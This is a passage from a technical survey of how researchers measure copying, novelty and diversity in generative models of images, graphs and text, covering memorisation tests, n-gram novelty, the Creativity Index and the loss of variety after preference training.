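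The penalty is weak when a model also makes good new images, because the wider curves around those images can still cover the held-out ones. When Dziarmaga and colleagues gradually replaced generated images with training images, FLD stayed nearly flat until almost all the images were copies. It became numerically unstable when all of them were. They also could not compute FLD for 30,000 ImageNet samples on a high-end consumer graphics card because it needed too much memory.

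The *generalisation gap* is a more direct sign of overfitting. It is FLD measured on training images minus FLD on held-out images, so a negative gap means the generated images fit the training set better than the held-out set. When Jiralerspong and colleagues tested four measures on altered copies, only the generalisation gap consistently detected the copying, although large alterations weakened the signal.

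Dziarmaga and colleagues compared the gap with their own measure, PALATE, which is based on whether samples are closer to the training or the test distribution. Across the CIFAR-10 generators, the rank correlation with the measured share of copies was 0.63 for the gap and 0.65 for PALATE, a difference that is not meaningful with so few models. Both measures also responded when the researchers replaced the training set with unseen images, whereas *C<sub>T</sub>* largely did not.

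PALATE is 0.5 when the two distances are equal and approaches 1 for a model that only copies, but all 13 generators scored between 0.5000 and 0.5018. Such small differences may help to rank models, but a user cannot work out from them how many images are copies. Stein and colleagues recommend searching for the copied images directly, even though this takes manual work and careful tuning.

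## Do graph generators learn structure or replay their training graphs?

Researchers usually judge graph generators by statistics such as the number of edges per node. Copies of the training graphs match these statistics almost perfectly, which is a weakness they share with FID. On small datasets, language models that generate graphs mostly replay their training graphs. The evidence that they learn structure is better when they train on millions of molecules, but it still has gaps.

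### Comparing graph statistics

*Generator-based Graph Generation via Heat Diffusion* (2026) follows the usual practice. For each node, it counts the edges, the triangles and the small patterns of up to four nodes that the node belongs to. It also computes each graph's spectrum, a list of numbers that reflects its overall shape. It then compares generated graphs with held-out ones by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

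$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here *x* and *x′* are the statistics of two generated graphs, and *y* and *y′* those of two held-out graphs. The similarity *k* is typically 1 for identical statistics and lower for different ones.

A model that memorises its training graph scores perfectly when evaluators compare its output with that same graph, as Wang, Weninger and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Growing Better Graphs With Latent-Variable Probabilistic Graph Grammars*. They proposed measuring the probability that the model gives to a held-out graph, which is zero if the model can only copy its training graph. *GraphGen* (Goyal, Jain and Ranu, 2020) made the same point about copying and reported novelty and uniqueness alongside graph statistics.

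Comparing the output with held-out graphs does not solve the problem if the test set is small. Suppose two different real graphs have an average similarity of *s*. For *m* samples from a perfect model and *h* held-out graphs, the usual estimate of squared MMD averages

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{h}\right)(1-s).$$

With 40 graphs of each kind and *s* = 0.9, this is 0.005. A program that only resampled 128 training graphs would average about 0.0058. Random variation between batches is typically larger than the difference between these two values.

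The perfect model's score would fall to 0.0002 with 1,024 graphs of each kind, so scores from different batch sizes are not comparable. Leaving out each graph's comparison with itself removes this bias, but the score still varies from batch to batch.

*PolyGraph Discrepancy* points out that MMD also has no natural scale, because its size depends on the choice of *k*. The paper instead trains a classifier to tell real graphs from generated ones, which gives a score with a fixed scale that becomes stable with more than about 256 graphs. This score is more reliable, but copies of a large training set would still be hard to tell from held-out graphs.

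Many of these statistics also ignore labels, such as which element each atom is. GraphRNN generates graphs without labels. In tests by Yamada and Sugiyama, it matched the edge and small-pattern counts slightly better than a language model did. When the comparison included labels, GraphRNN's MMD was 0.753, while the language model's was less than 0.001.

### Tokens and subgraph counts

Yamada and Sugiyama trained transformers of the LLaMA type from scratch to write graphs as sequences. Their main model had 132 million parameters. In the main format, each edge is one token, which contains the numbers and labels of its two nodes and the label of the edge. Ethanol, without its hydrogen atoms, becomes two tokens:

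$$(0,\,1,\,\mathrm{C},\,\text{single},\,\mathrm{C}),\quad (1,\,2,\,\mathrm{C},\,\text{single},\,\mathrm{O}).$$

Starting from the oxygen atom would give a different list, but the software always keeps the canonical one. A second format describes the graph as a series of instructions, such as adding a node or an edge. Its sequences are about three to four times as long but use far fewer kinds of token.

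To see whether the generated graphs had the right structure, Yamada and Sugiyama used gSpan, a program that finds every connected pattern occurring in at least a given share of a set of graphs. They set the cut-off at 10%. The *support* of a pattern *g* in a set *D* is

$$\mathrm{supp}_D(g)=\frac{\text{number of graphs in } D \text{ that contain } g}{\text{number of graphs in } D}.$$

They then ranked the patterns by support in the training graphs and in the generated graphs, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation compares only the order of the patterns, so it is still 1 if three patterns occur in 60%, 40% and 15% of the training graphs but 90%, 20% and 12% of the generated ones.

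Finally, they scored ten batches from a training-set resampler in the same way, to see what copying alone could achieve.

### Results on five small datasets

Three of the datasets contain molecules and two contain protein structures. The table shows results for 1,024 generated graphs per dataset. The resampler's correlation is the median of its ten batches, and its uniqueness comes from the formula given earlier.

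| Dataset | Training graphs | Copies | Correlation: model | Correlation: resampler | Uniqueness: model | Uniqueness: resampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | 82.8% | 0.976 | 0.990 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| PTC_MR | 344 | 98.3% | 0.950 | 0.973 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 100% | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 89.1% | 0.988 | 0.983 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 100% | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

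The resampler matched or beat the model on every dataset except PROTEINS, although the correlations look excellent. On PROTEINS, the model's score was well within the range of the resampler's ten batches. The results for the second format were similar.

This much copying is unsurprising given how long the models trained. The training budget of 80 million tokens equals roughly 20,000 passes through MUTAG and 600 through NCI1.

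Dataset size alone explains more than 95% of the variation in uniqueness between the five datasets. The model trained on NCI1 had the highest uniqueness, even though every output was a copy, because a batch of 1,024 is small compared with 4,110 training graphs. The model trained on MUTAG had slightly higher uniqueness than the resampler because some of its output was new.

The other four models produced more repeated graphs than the resampler would. Duplicates in the training data explain part of the gap for NCI1, which has only 3,947 distinct graphs. On ENZYMES, the gap is too large for duplicates or chance to explain, so the model must reproduce some training graphs more often than others.

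The sampling settings probably contribute to this. By default, the software considered only the 50 most likely tokens at each step and dropped the least likely of those. Without these restrictions, copies fell from 98.3% to 35.8% of the output on PTC_MR, while the correlation fell only from 0.950 to 0.925. With the restrictions restored, raising the temperature to 1.2 cut copies to 12.3% but lowered the correlation to 0.668. On NCI1, copies made up at least 94% of the output under every setting.

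### Did the model learn any structure before it copied?

Yamada and Sugiyama also scored the MUTAG model during training:

| Training step | Copies | Uniqueness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 1,200 | 3.1% | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 2,400 | 18.0% | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 6,000 | 64.5% | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 12,000 | 79.8% | 0.21 | 0.99 |

They conclude that the model learned structure while it was memorising. The table also supports a more favourable reading, in which the model learned much of the structure before it did most of its copying. At step 2,400, 82% of the output was new and the correlation had already reached 0.89. Scoring the new graphs separately at that step would help to settle the question.

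### Results on 3.7 million molecules

Yamada and Sugiyama then trained a model of the same size on PCQM4Mv2, a collection of 3.7 million molecules. Copies fell to 31.7% of the output, while the correlation stayed at 0.976. Every molecule in the batch was different, but this is not evidence of learning, because a resampler drawing from more than three million training molecules would also produce no repeats in most batches of 1,024.

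This model had more data, but it also made only 50 passes through it, far fewer than the models trained on small datasets. A model with 451 million parameters that made only 12 passes copied less, at 19.8%, so training time matters at this scale too. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment how much of the fall in copying came from more data and how much from fewer passes.

It is also unclear whether the remaining copies are memorisation, since a perfect model would generate some training molecules too. Counting matches with held-out molecules, as suggested earlier for other datasets, would help to settle this. The training set was 90% of the collection. If it was chosen at random, a model that generated 325 training molecules without favouring them should also have generated about 36 of the held-out molecules. The paper does not report how many it generated.

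To check whether copies caused the high correlation, Yamada and Sugiyama removed them and compared the remaining 679 molecules with a sample of 10,000 training molecules. The correlation was 0.789, almost the same as the 0.793 for the whole batch in this analysis. For two other model sizes, the scores with and without copies differed by at most 0.026.

This is the best evidence in the study that a model learned structure, although it is unclear why both scores are so far below 0.976. The paper attributes the difference to using a single training sample. But across five such samples in the main analysis, the correlation had a standard deviation of only 0.005, so something else must have changed.

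The test also removes only exact copies, so a program like AddCarbon, which makes a small change to a training molecule, could get a high correlation too. Measuring how close new and held-out molecules are to the training set, as in the data-copying test, would help rule this out.

### Are rare patterns really missing?

The models reproduced the most common 90% of patterns well, but not the rarest 10%. On the small datasets, 13% to 22% of the rarest group, weighted by support, was missing, and the correlation for the patterns that did appear was only 0.26 to 0.56. On PCQM4Mv2, the missing share was 7% and the correlation was 0.41. Yamada and Sugiyama conclude that language models consistently fail to learn rare patterns.

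Much of this could be sampling error. The analysis includes only patterns found in at least 10% of training graphs, so the "rare" ones are those closest to that cut-off. A pattern also counts as missing if it occurs in fewer than 10% of the generated graphs.

Suppose a pattern's true support is 10.5%. In a batch of 1,024 graphs from a perfect model, its measured support has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so the pattern would fall below 10% and count as missing about 30% of the time. Sampling error would also distort the ranking. If the true supports were spread evenly between 10% and 11%, even a perfect model would have a correlation of only about 0.3.

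Comparison with a resampler would show how much of the gap is due to chance, but the study makes that comparison only for the overall scores. The paper acknowledges that 1,024 samples are too few to cover the rarest patterns well.

When Yamada and Sugiyama lowered the cut-off to 1%, the overall correlation fell on all three datasets where they tried this, for example from 0.976 to 0.888 on MUTAG. This drop is also hard to interpret without a resampler, because a pattern with 1% support should occur in only about ten graphs per batch.

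### A diffusion model that rarely copies

DiGress, a diffusion model for labelled graphs, copied at most 2% of its output on the five small datasets. Its correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.93, lower than those of the language models. Its highest correlation, 0.93 on NCI1, is better evidence of learning than the language model's 0.990 on the same dataset, because none of DiGress's graphs were copies, while all of the language model's were.

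DiGress did much worse on PCQM4Mv2. None of its 200 molecules were copies, but 47% of even the most common group of patterns was missing. When missing patterns were counted as having zero support, its correlation was 0.25, compared with 0.976 for the language model. Its perfect novelty is mostly a sign of poor fit. The smaller batch makes the comparison less precise but cannot explain why so many common patterns were missing.

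### Generators trained on a single graph

Some generators learn from one large graph, such as a network of academic papers and their citations. As *Beyond MMD* (2025) notes, MMD does not suit this case because it compares collections of graphs. If the generator keeps the identity of each node, evaluators can instead count how many individual edges it copies. *Edge overlap* is the number of edges that the original and generated graphs share, divided by the number that occur in either:

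$$J=\frac{|E\cap\hat E|}{|E\cup\hat E|}.$$

If the two graphs have the same number of edges, the share of edges copied is 2*J*/(1 + *J*), so an overlap of *J* = 0.44 means that about 61% of the edges are copies.

*Scalable Hierarchical Graph Generation via Soft Community Structure* (October 2026) introduces a generator called SCHEMA and compares it with earlier ones. The table gives results for Cora ML, a citation network of 2,995 papers. *Self-overlap* is the average overlap between two graphs from the same generator. The last two columns show the number of triangles and the ratio of edges between communities to edges within them, both relative to the original graph, where 1 is ideal.

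| Generator | Edge overlap | Self-overlap | Triangles | Between/within communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaGess | 0.815 | 0.735 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| CELL | 0.442 | 0.284 | 0.40 | 2.44 |
| NetGAN | 0.174 | 0.094 | 0.49 | 1.81 |
| SCHEMA | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.28 | 1.03 |
| Configuration model | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.10 | 6.65 |

SaGess had the best triangle count but copied about 90% of the edges. SCHEMA copied about 7% and matched the balance between communities, but produced too few triangles. Earlier theoretical work helps explain this trade-off by showing that a model that chooses each edge independently, as SCHEMA does, cannot produce as many triangles as a real network without copying many of its edges.

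The overlaps for CELL and NetGAN show little about how prone these methods are to copying. Both stop training once the generated graph reaches a preset overlap with the original, so the user decides how much they copy.

Low overlap with the training graph does not show generalisation either. The configuration model, which keeps each node's number of edges but otherwise connects nodes at random, copied almost no edges but also failed to reproduce the communities. On a network of products that customers bought together, NetGAN had an edge overlap of 0.027 but a self-overlap of 0.801, which means it produced nearly the same wrong graph each time.

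Some copying is unavoidable. In Citeseer, another citation network, 16.4% of the papers are either isolated or in pairs linked only to each other. A generator that keeps these groups separate can place their edges in very few ways. SCHEMA reproduced the neighbours of 18.3% of the nodes almost exactly. This does not by itself show memorisation, because 28.6% of the nodes kept almost the same neighbours when the researchers randomly rewired the original graph, preserving each node's number of edges and the number of links between communities.

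Among the 2,215 nodes whose neighbours a random choice would rarely reproduce, SCHEMA reproduced the neighbours of 4, while CELL reproduced those of 299.

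## How are novelty and uniqueness measured in generated text?

Checking whether a whole text appears in the training data is nearly useless for a language model, because almost every long answer is new. If a writer had only two reasonable choices for each word of a 200-word answer, there would still be about 10<sup>60</sup> possible answers. A model that copied a 200-word article and changed one word would also score 100% for novelty on this test. Researchers therefore look for copied sequences of words within the text instead.

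### N-gram novelty

An *n-gram* is a sequence of *n* consecutive words, and *n-gram novelty* is the share of a text's n-grams that do not occur in the training data. Suppose the training data are two sentences, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog slept on the sofa", and a model writes "the cat slept on the mat".

| *n* | N-grams in the new sentence | Absent from the training data | N-gram novelty |
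|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 ("cat slept") | 20% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 100% |

Any longer sequence that contains "cat slept" is also new, so novelty never falls as *n* grows. It falls as the training set grows, because the set then contains more phrases. A score of 50% therefore means little without a score for human writing on the same task, measured with the same *n* and the same collection of text. The collection must not contain that human writing, or its novelty would be zero.

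McCoy and colleagues introduced a set of analyses called RAVEN in a 2023 study of copying by GPT-2, an early language model. According to *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-2 tended to copy large chunks of its training data, and its most novel passages were often incoherent. In 2024, Merrill and colleagues released Rusty-DAWG, a tool that searches very large training sets quickly, and compared the n-gram novelty of generated and human text.

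Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to ordinary requests, such as writing a tutorial or a film review, with 10 terabytes of web text. They looked for every string of at least 50 characters that appeared in both. These strings made up 7% to 15% of the output of GPT-4o, Claude 3 and other models of that year, depending on the model. The median share was zero for stories and explanations that people wrote in response to the same prompts.

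Some of the matches were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", but these cannot explain all of the overlap. When the models wrote news articles, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before their training cutoff as for later events.

Explanatory writing overlapped with text on the web three to ten times as much as creative writing did. Only about 2.5% of answers contained a 100-character match, and 0.01% contained a 1,000-character match.

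Human baselines can also contain copied text. The average overlap for human film reviews was over 7%, although the median was zero. Aerni and colleagues checked 135 reviews that consisted almost entirely of matches and found that 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site.

### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combined many values of *n* into one score. For a minimum length *L*, they find every sequence of *L* or more words that also occurs on the web, and calculate the share of the text's words that lie outside all of these matches. They call this share *L-uniqueness*, although it measures novelty and not uniqueness in the sense used here. The *Creativity Index* adds it up over a range of lengths:

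$$\text{Creativity Index} = \sum_{L} \text{uniq}(x, L).$$

In the example above, the matches of three or more words are "slept on the" and "on the mat". They cover four of the six words, so L-uniqueness is 0.33 at *L* = 3. It is 0 at *L* = 2 and 1 at *L* = 4, so the index over these three lengths is 1.33.

Lu and colleagues compared published novels, poems and famous speeches with texts from five language models, including ChatGPT. The models continued from the first sentence of a human text. The reference collection had 900 million web documents. The index was higher for the human texts than for the models' texts, by 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches. The human writers were accomplished, so the gap might be smaller for ordinary writers.

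The reference collection was too old for GPT-4, so Lu and colleagues compared GPT-4's novels with text from three other language models. The index for human writing was 30% higher. This shows that GPT-4's writing resembles other models' text more than human writing does, which is only indirect evidence about GPT-4's training data.

### Paraphrase and copied ideas

Exact matching easily misses paraphrased copies. If a program copies an article but replaces every fifth word with an unexpected synonym, every 5-gram contains a replaced word, so the 5-gram novelty is 100% even though four-fifths of the words are copied.

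Lu and colleagues therefore also counted close paraphrases, which they detected by comparing the meanings of individual words. Counting these raised the human advantage for novels from 52% to 103%, so exact matching had missed much of the models' overlap with the web.

Even this method would miss a plot or an argument retold in entirely new words. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that several studies found research ideas from language models were often rephrased versions of existing ones, but that others reached a different conclusion. Originality is hard to establish when the training data include most of the internet.

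Copied ideas are easier to detect in computer code, because software can run two programs and compare the results. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) does this and finds copied functions that comparing the text alone misses.

### Do experts find novel phrases creative?

Saakyan and colleagues asked 26 professional writers to judge short expressions from human and generated fiction, collecting 8,618 ratings. An expression counted as creative if it seemed original, made sense on its own and fitted its context. The researchers also scored each expression's n-gram novelty against the training data of two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2.

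The odds that an expression was creative nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty. Yet the writers did not call expressions in the most novel quarter creative in about 91% of their ratings. They called only about 7% of all expressions original, so a high figure would be expected for any group of expressions.

N-gram novelty can also miss creativity, as a quarter of the creative expressions scored below average on it. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses ordinary phrases but foreshadows something in the story.

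For each standard deviation increase in novelty, the odds that an expression fitted its context fell by about 38% for OLMo-2 and 16% for OLMo, but did not change for human writers. A score that rewards n-gram novelty alone would therefore rate some of the models' worst phrases highly.

The Creativity Index did somewhat better. It predicted which of two passages experts preferred, but it did not significantly improve the prediction once the researchers included novelty ratings from GPT-5.

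### How much training text can models recite?

Tests of verbatim recall measure what a model *can* reproduce, rather than how original its usual output is. Researchers typically give the model the start of a training document and check whether its continuation matches the original word for word.

The result depends on how often they try. If a model completes a passage correctly with probability *z*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

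$$1-(1-z)^k.$$

With *z* = 1%, this is 1% for one attempt and 63% for a hundred. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal paper, cites earlier estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences and warns that each is an average for one procedure, model and dataset.

Recent tests of OLMo 3, an open model with public training data, found low rates:

- In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), 1.28% of outputs contained a long exact match with the training data. These came from only 1.8% of the prompts, which produced a match in about seven attempts out of ten.
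- In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, OLMo 3 reproduced 0.5% of functions almost word for word when a comparison model that had not trained on them did not. The comparison excludes functions that any good model would write in the same way.

Memorisation rates have moved in different directions for different families of models. Each new generation of Google's Gemma models has reproduced less of its training data, according to *VaultGemma* (2025). The paper also describes a version trained with *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one example can influence a model. A test on about a million training samples found no memorisation in that version.

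*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Meta's later Llama models reproduce more memorised text than earlier ones. The amount varied greatly from book to book, which an average rate would not show.

Exact recall also misses slightly altered copies. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to count an output as a copy if a small number of edits would turn it into the original. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), approximate copies were about 24 times as common as exact ones.

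### The effect of repeated text

Models are much more likely to recite text that occurs many times in their training data. When researchers gave OLMo 3 the start of a training document, it recited the continuation 0.2% of the time for the least repeated passages and 2.8% of the time for the most repeated. *Merlin* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which removing repeated passages cut verbatim recall about tenfold, and near-duplicates had about 0.8 times the effect of exact duplicates.

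Repetition also matters in fine-tuning, where a trained model learns from a smaller, specialised dataset. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) finds that when the dataset contains many duplicates, the number of copies of a text is a good predictor of whether a model will memorise it.

### Measuring memorisation in bits

A correct continuation does not prove that a model memorised the text. A model that can multiply may give the value of 2<sup>100</sup> without having seen it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates memorisation from generalisation by comparing the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. In practice, the reference model is often a larger model trained on much more text.

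A model that gives a text probability *p* can compress it to about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. *Unintended memorisation* is the number of bits that the trained model saves compared with the reference model:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \max\left(0,\; \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{trained}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}\right).$$

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits. If both models can calculate 2<sup>100</sup>, they need nearly the same number of bits to encode the answer, and Morris and colleagues count it as generalisation.

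"How much do language models memorize?" measures how much a model can store by training small transformers on random strings, which leave nothing to generalise. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

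The exact figure depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. Both figures are what models reached in training, so the true limits could be higher.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. One such model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it could store only about 0.002 bits per token. This is too little to store most of the text, but the model could still reproduce some of it. If each 50-token passage required 150 bits beyond what the model's general knowledge supplies, the model could store about 190 million passages, or 0.06% of its training data.

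Morris and colleagues also trained models on deduplicated web text. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. Those trained on large datasets completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so generalisation could explain all of their successes. The same comparison with held-out data makes copying measurable in images and molecules.

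A model can also retain information about a text that it cannot reproduce. In some of these experiments, the model could not complete any passage, but its loss on a passage was enough to determine quite reliably whether that passage had been in the training set.

### Variety across answers to one prompt

Exact uniqueness is as uninformative for text as whole-text novelty, because two answers with the same content rarely use the same words. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) instead count two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different names count as one. They apply this test with a classifier, whose outputs matched human judgements 79% of the time.

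Twenty models each answered 1,100 questions ten times. The questions ranged from requests for a riddle to requests for advice on cars. The second score in the table also accounts for quality. It gives no credit for repeated answers and less credit for later ones, because a user may have stopped asking by then.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Usefulness (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |
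| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.24 for usefulness, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained very little from its other nine answers. The smallest Llama model was the most varied, but many of its answers were poor.

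Ten samples should not always give ten different answers. For example, ten rolls of a fair 20-sided die show only about eight different numbers on average. A narrow range can also be suspicious, as when GPT-4o's sample of five imaginary rolls stayed between 13 and 17.

As a human baseline, eight of the researchers each answered 100 of the questions once. Together they gave more varied answers than most of the models. However, this compares a model with a group of people, and one person asked ten times for the best car would probably name the same car each time. When the models could see their previous answers and had to give a different one, they roughly matched the group, so the low scores do not mean that the models had no other answers to give.

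### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Different models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured their similarity in a feature space, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8. For answers from two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

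Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8.

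Some of the effect remained, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues also describe the unrelated requests as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

In the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, Jiang and colleagues saw two main clusters of answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the original answers and found that 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. The answers were therefore less varied than two equal clusters would be, although there were many rare alternatives.

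Nobody has yet collected a good human baseline for these requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried, but they suspected that most of the answers they received came from language models. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that matched human writing might also make that comparison often.

Prompting models to write as a poet who avoids clichés reduced the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, but it did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

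### Why preference training reduces variety

Chatbots go through further training after they learn to predict text. In preference training, they learn to give answers that people rate highly. A common version rewards high ratings and penalises distance from the original model. If *p*(*y*) is the original probability of answer *y*, *r*(*y*) is its rating and β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

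$$q(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model has ten equally likely answers and one is rated one point higher than the rest. With β = 0.25, that answer's probability rises from 10% to 86%. The model will repeat itself much more, even if none of the ten answers appears in its training data. This is a form of mode collapse, so low variety alone is not evidence of copying.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety OLMo 3's answers lost at each stage of post-training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and compared the answers' meanings. The table shows changes as a percentage of the original model's variety. The first stage trains on example answers, the second on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third on automatically scored attempts.

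| Version | Example answers | Preference pairs | Scored attempts | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (third stage only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Training on preference pairs caused only part of the loss of variety. The Think version lost most of its variety earlier, while learning from examples written by just two other models.

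On a story-writing task, the Think version's wording became more varied, rising from 0.23 to 0.80, while its meaning became less varied, falling from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting different words would not have detected the loss of variety in meaning.

Preference training may increase the reuse of existing phrases. Lu and colleagues found that it lowered the Creativity Index by 30% on average, but by only 9% when they also counted paraphrases as reuse. They suspect that the models had picked up a style that people prefer. Finding out whether a particular answer is a copy still requires searching the training data, including the example answers.

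### What takes the place of validity?

The theory of language generation described earlier assumes a fixed set of valid strings, but open-ended writing has no such set. Correct grammar is too weak a test of validity, because nonsense can be grammatical.

For mathematics and code, correctness can serve as the measure of validity. A model that stops making mistakes will give fewer different answers, so a loss of variety can come partly from having fewer errors. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again among correct answers only. They found that 83% of the loss remained on a task with strict formatting instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of simple programming problems, where most of the loss therefore came from removing errors.

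For other writing, researchers rely on judgement. Saakyan and colleagues asked experts whether each expression made sense and fitted its context, while NoveltyBench uses a neural network to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Both methods measure quality more than whether the text follows a rule. When Saakyan and colleagues tested language models as judges, the models were much worse at finding expressions that did not fit their context than at finding original ones.

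### Tasks where every answer can be checked

Nagarajan and colleagues avoided these problems by using small artificial tasks, where software can check exactly whether an output is coherent, distinct from other outputs and absent from the training set. They combine these checks into a VUN (validity, uniqueness and novelty) score, in which validity means coherence.

In one task, a hidden network links each parent to many children, and a valid output consists of two children followed by a parent they share. The easiest way to create one is to choose the parent first. But a model trained to predict the next token receives both children as input before it predicts the parent, so it can look up the parent they share without learning to plan ahead.

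The model then has to learn which second child can follow each first child. With 10 parents and 100 children each, there are about 100,000 such pairs but only 1,000 links between parents and children. Next-token training therefore needs far more examples to generalise, and it tends to memorise when it has fewer.

The researchers compared it with *multi-token* training, in which the model predicts the whole output at once without seeing the correct earlier tokens. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter language model on four tasks. Two required finding connections in a hidden network, and two required listing the links of a circle or a line in scrambled order. Adding multi-token training raised the score on all four, by nearly five times on the hidden-network tasks. Most of the improvement came from the model copying less.

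A small diffusion model, which also works on all the tokens together, scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size. It copied less on the hidden-network tasks but slightly more on the other two. The earlier experiment with masked diffusion on Wikipedia text showed that diffusion does not prevent memorisation in general.

Another change improved uniqueness but did not reduce copying. The researchers put a random string in front of each training example and gave the model new random strings when generating. The outputs varied even when the model always chose its most likely next token. The researchers do not fully understand why this works, since the strings were unrelated to the examples.

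It is unclear how much of this carries over to ordinary writing. The advantage of multi-token training should shrink as the training set grows, and on some tasks every method still produced too little variety. In a first test on news summarisation, the larger models wrote slightly more varied summaries of the same quality after multi-token training, but the smaller ones did not.
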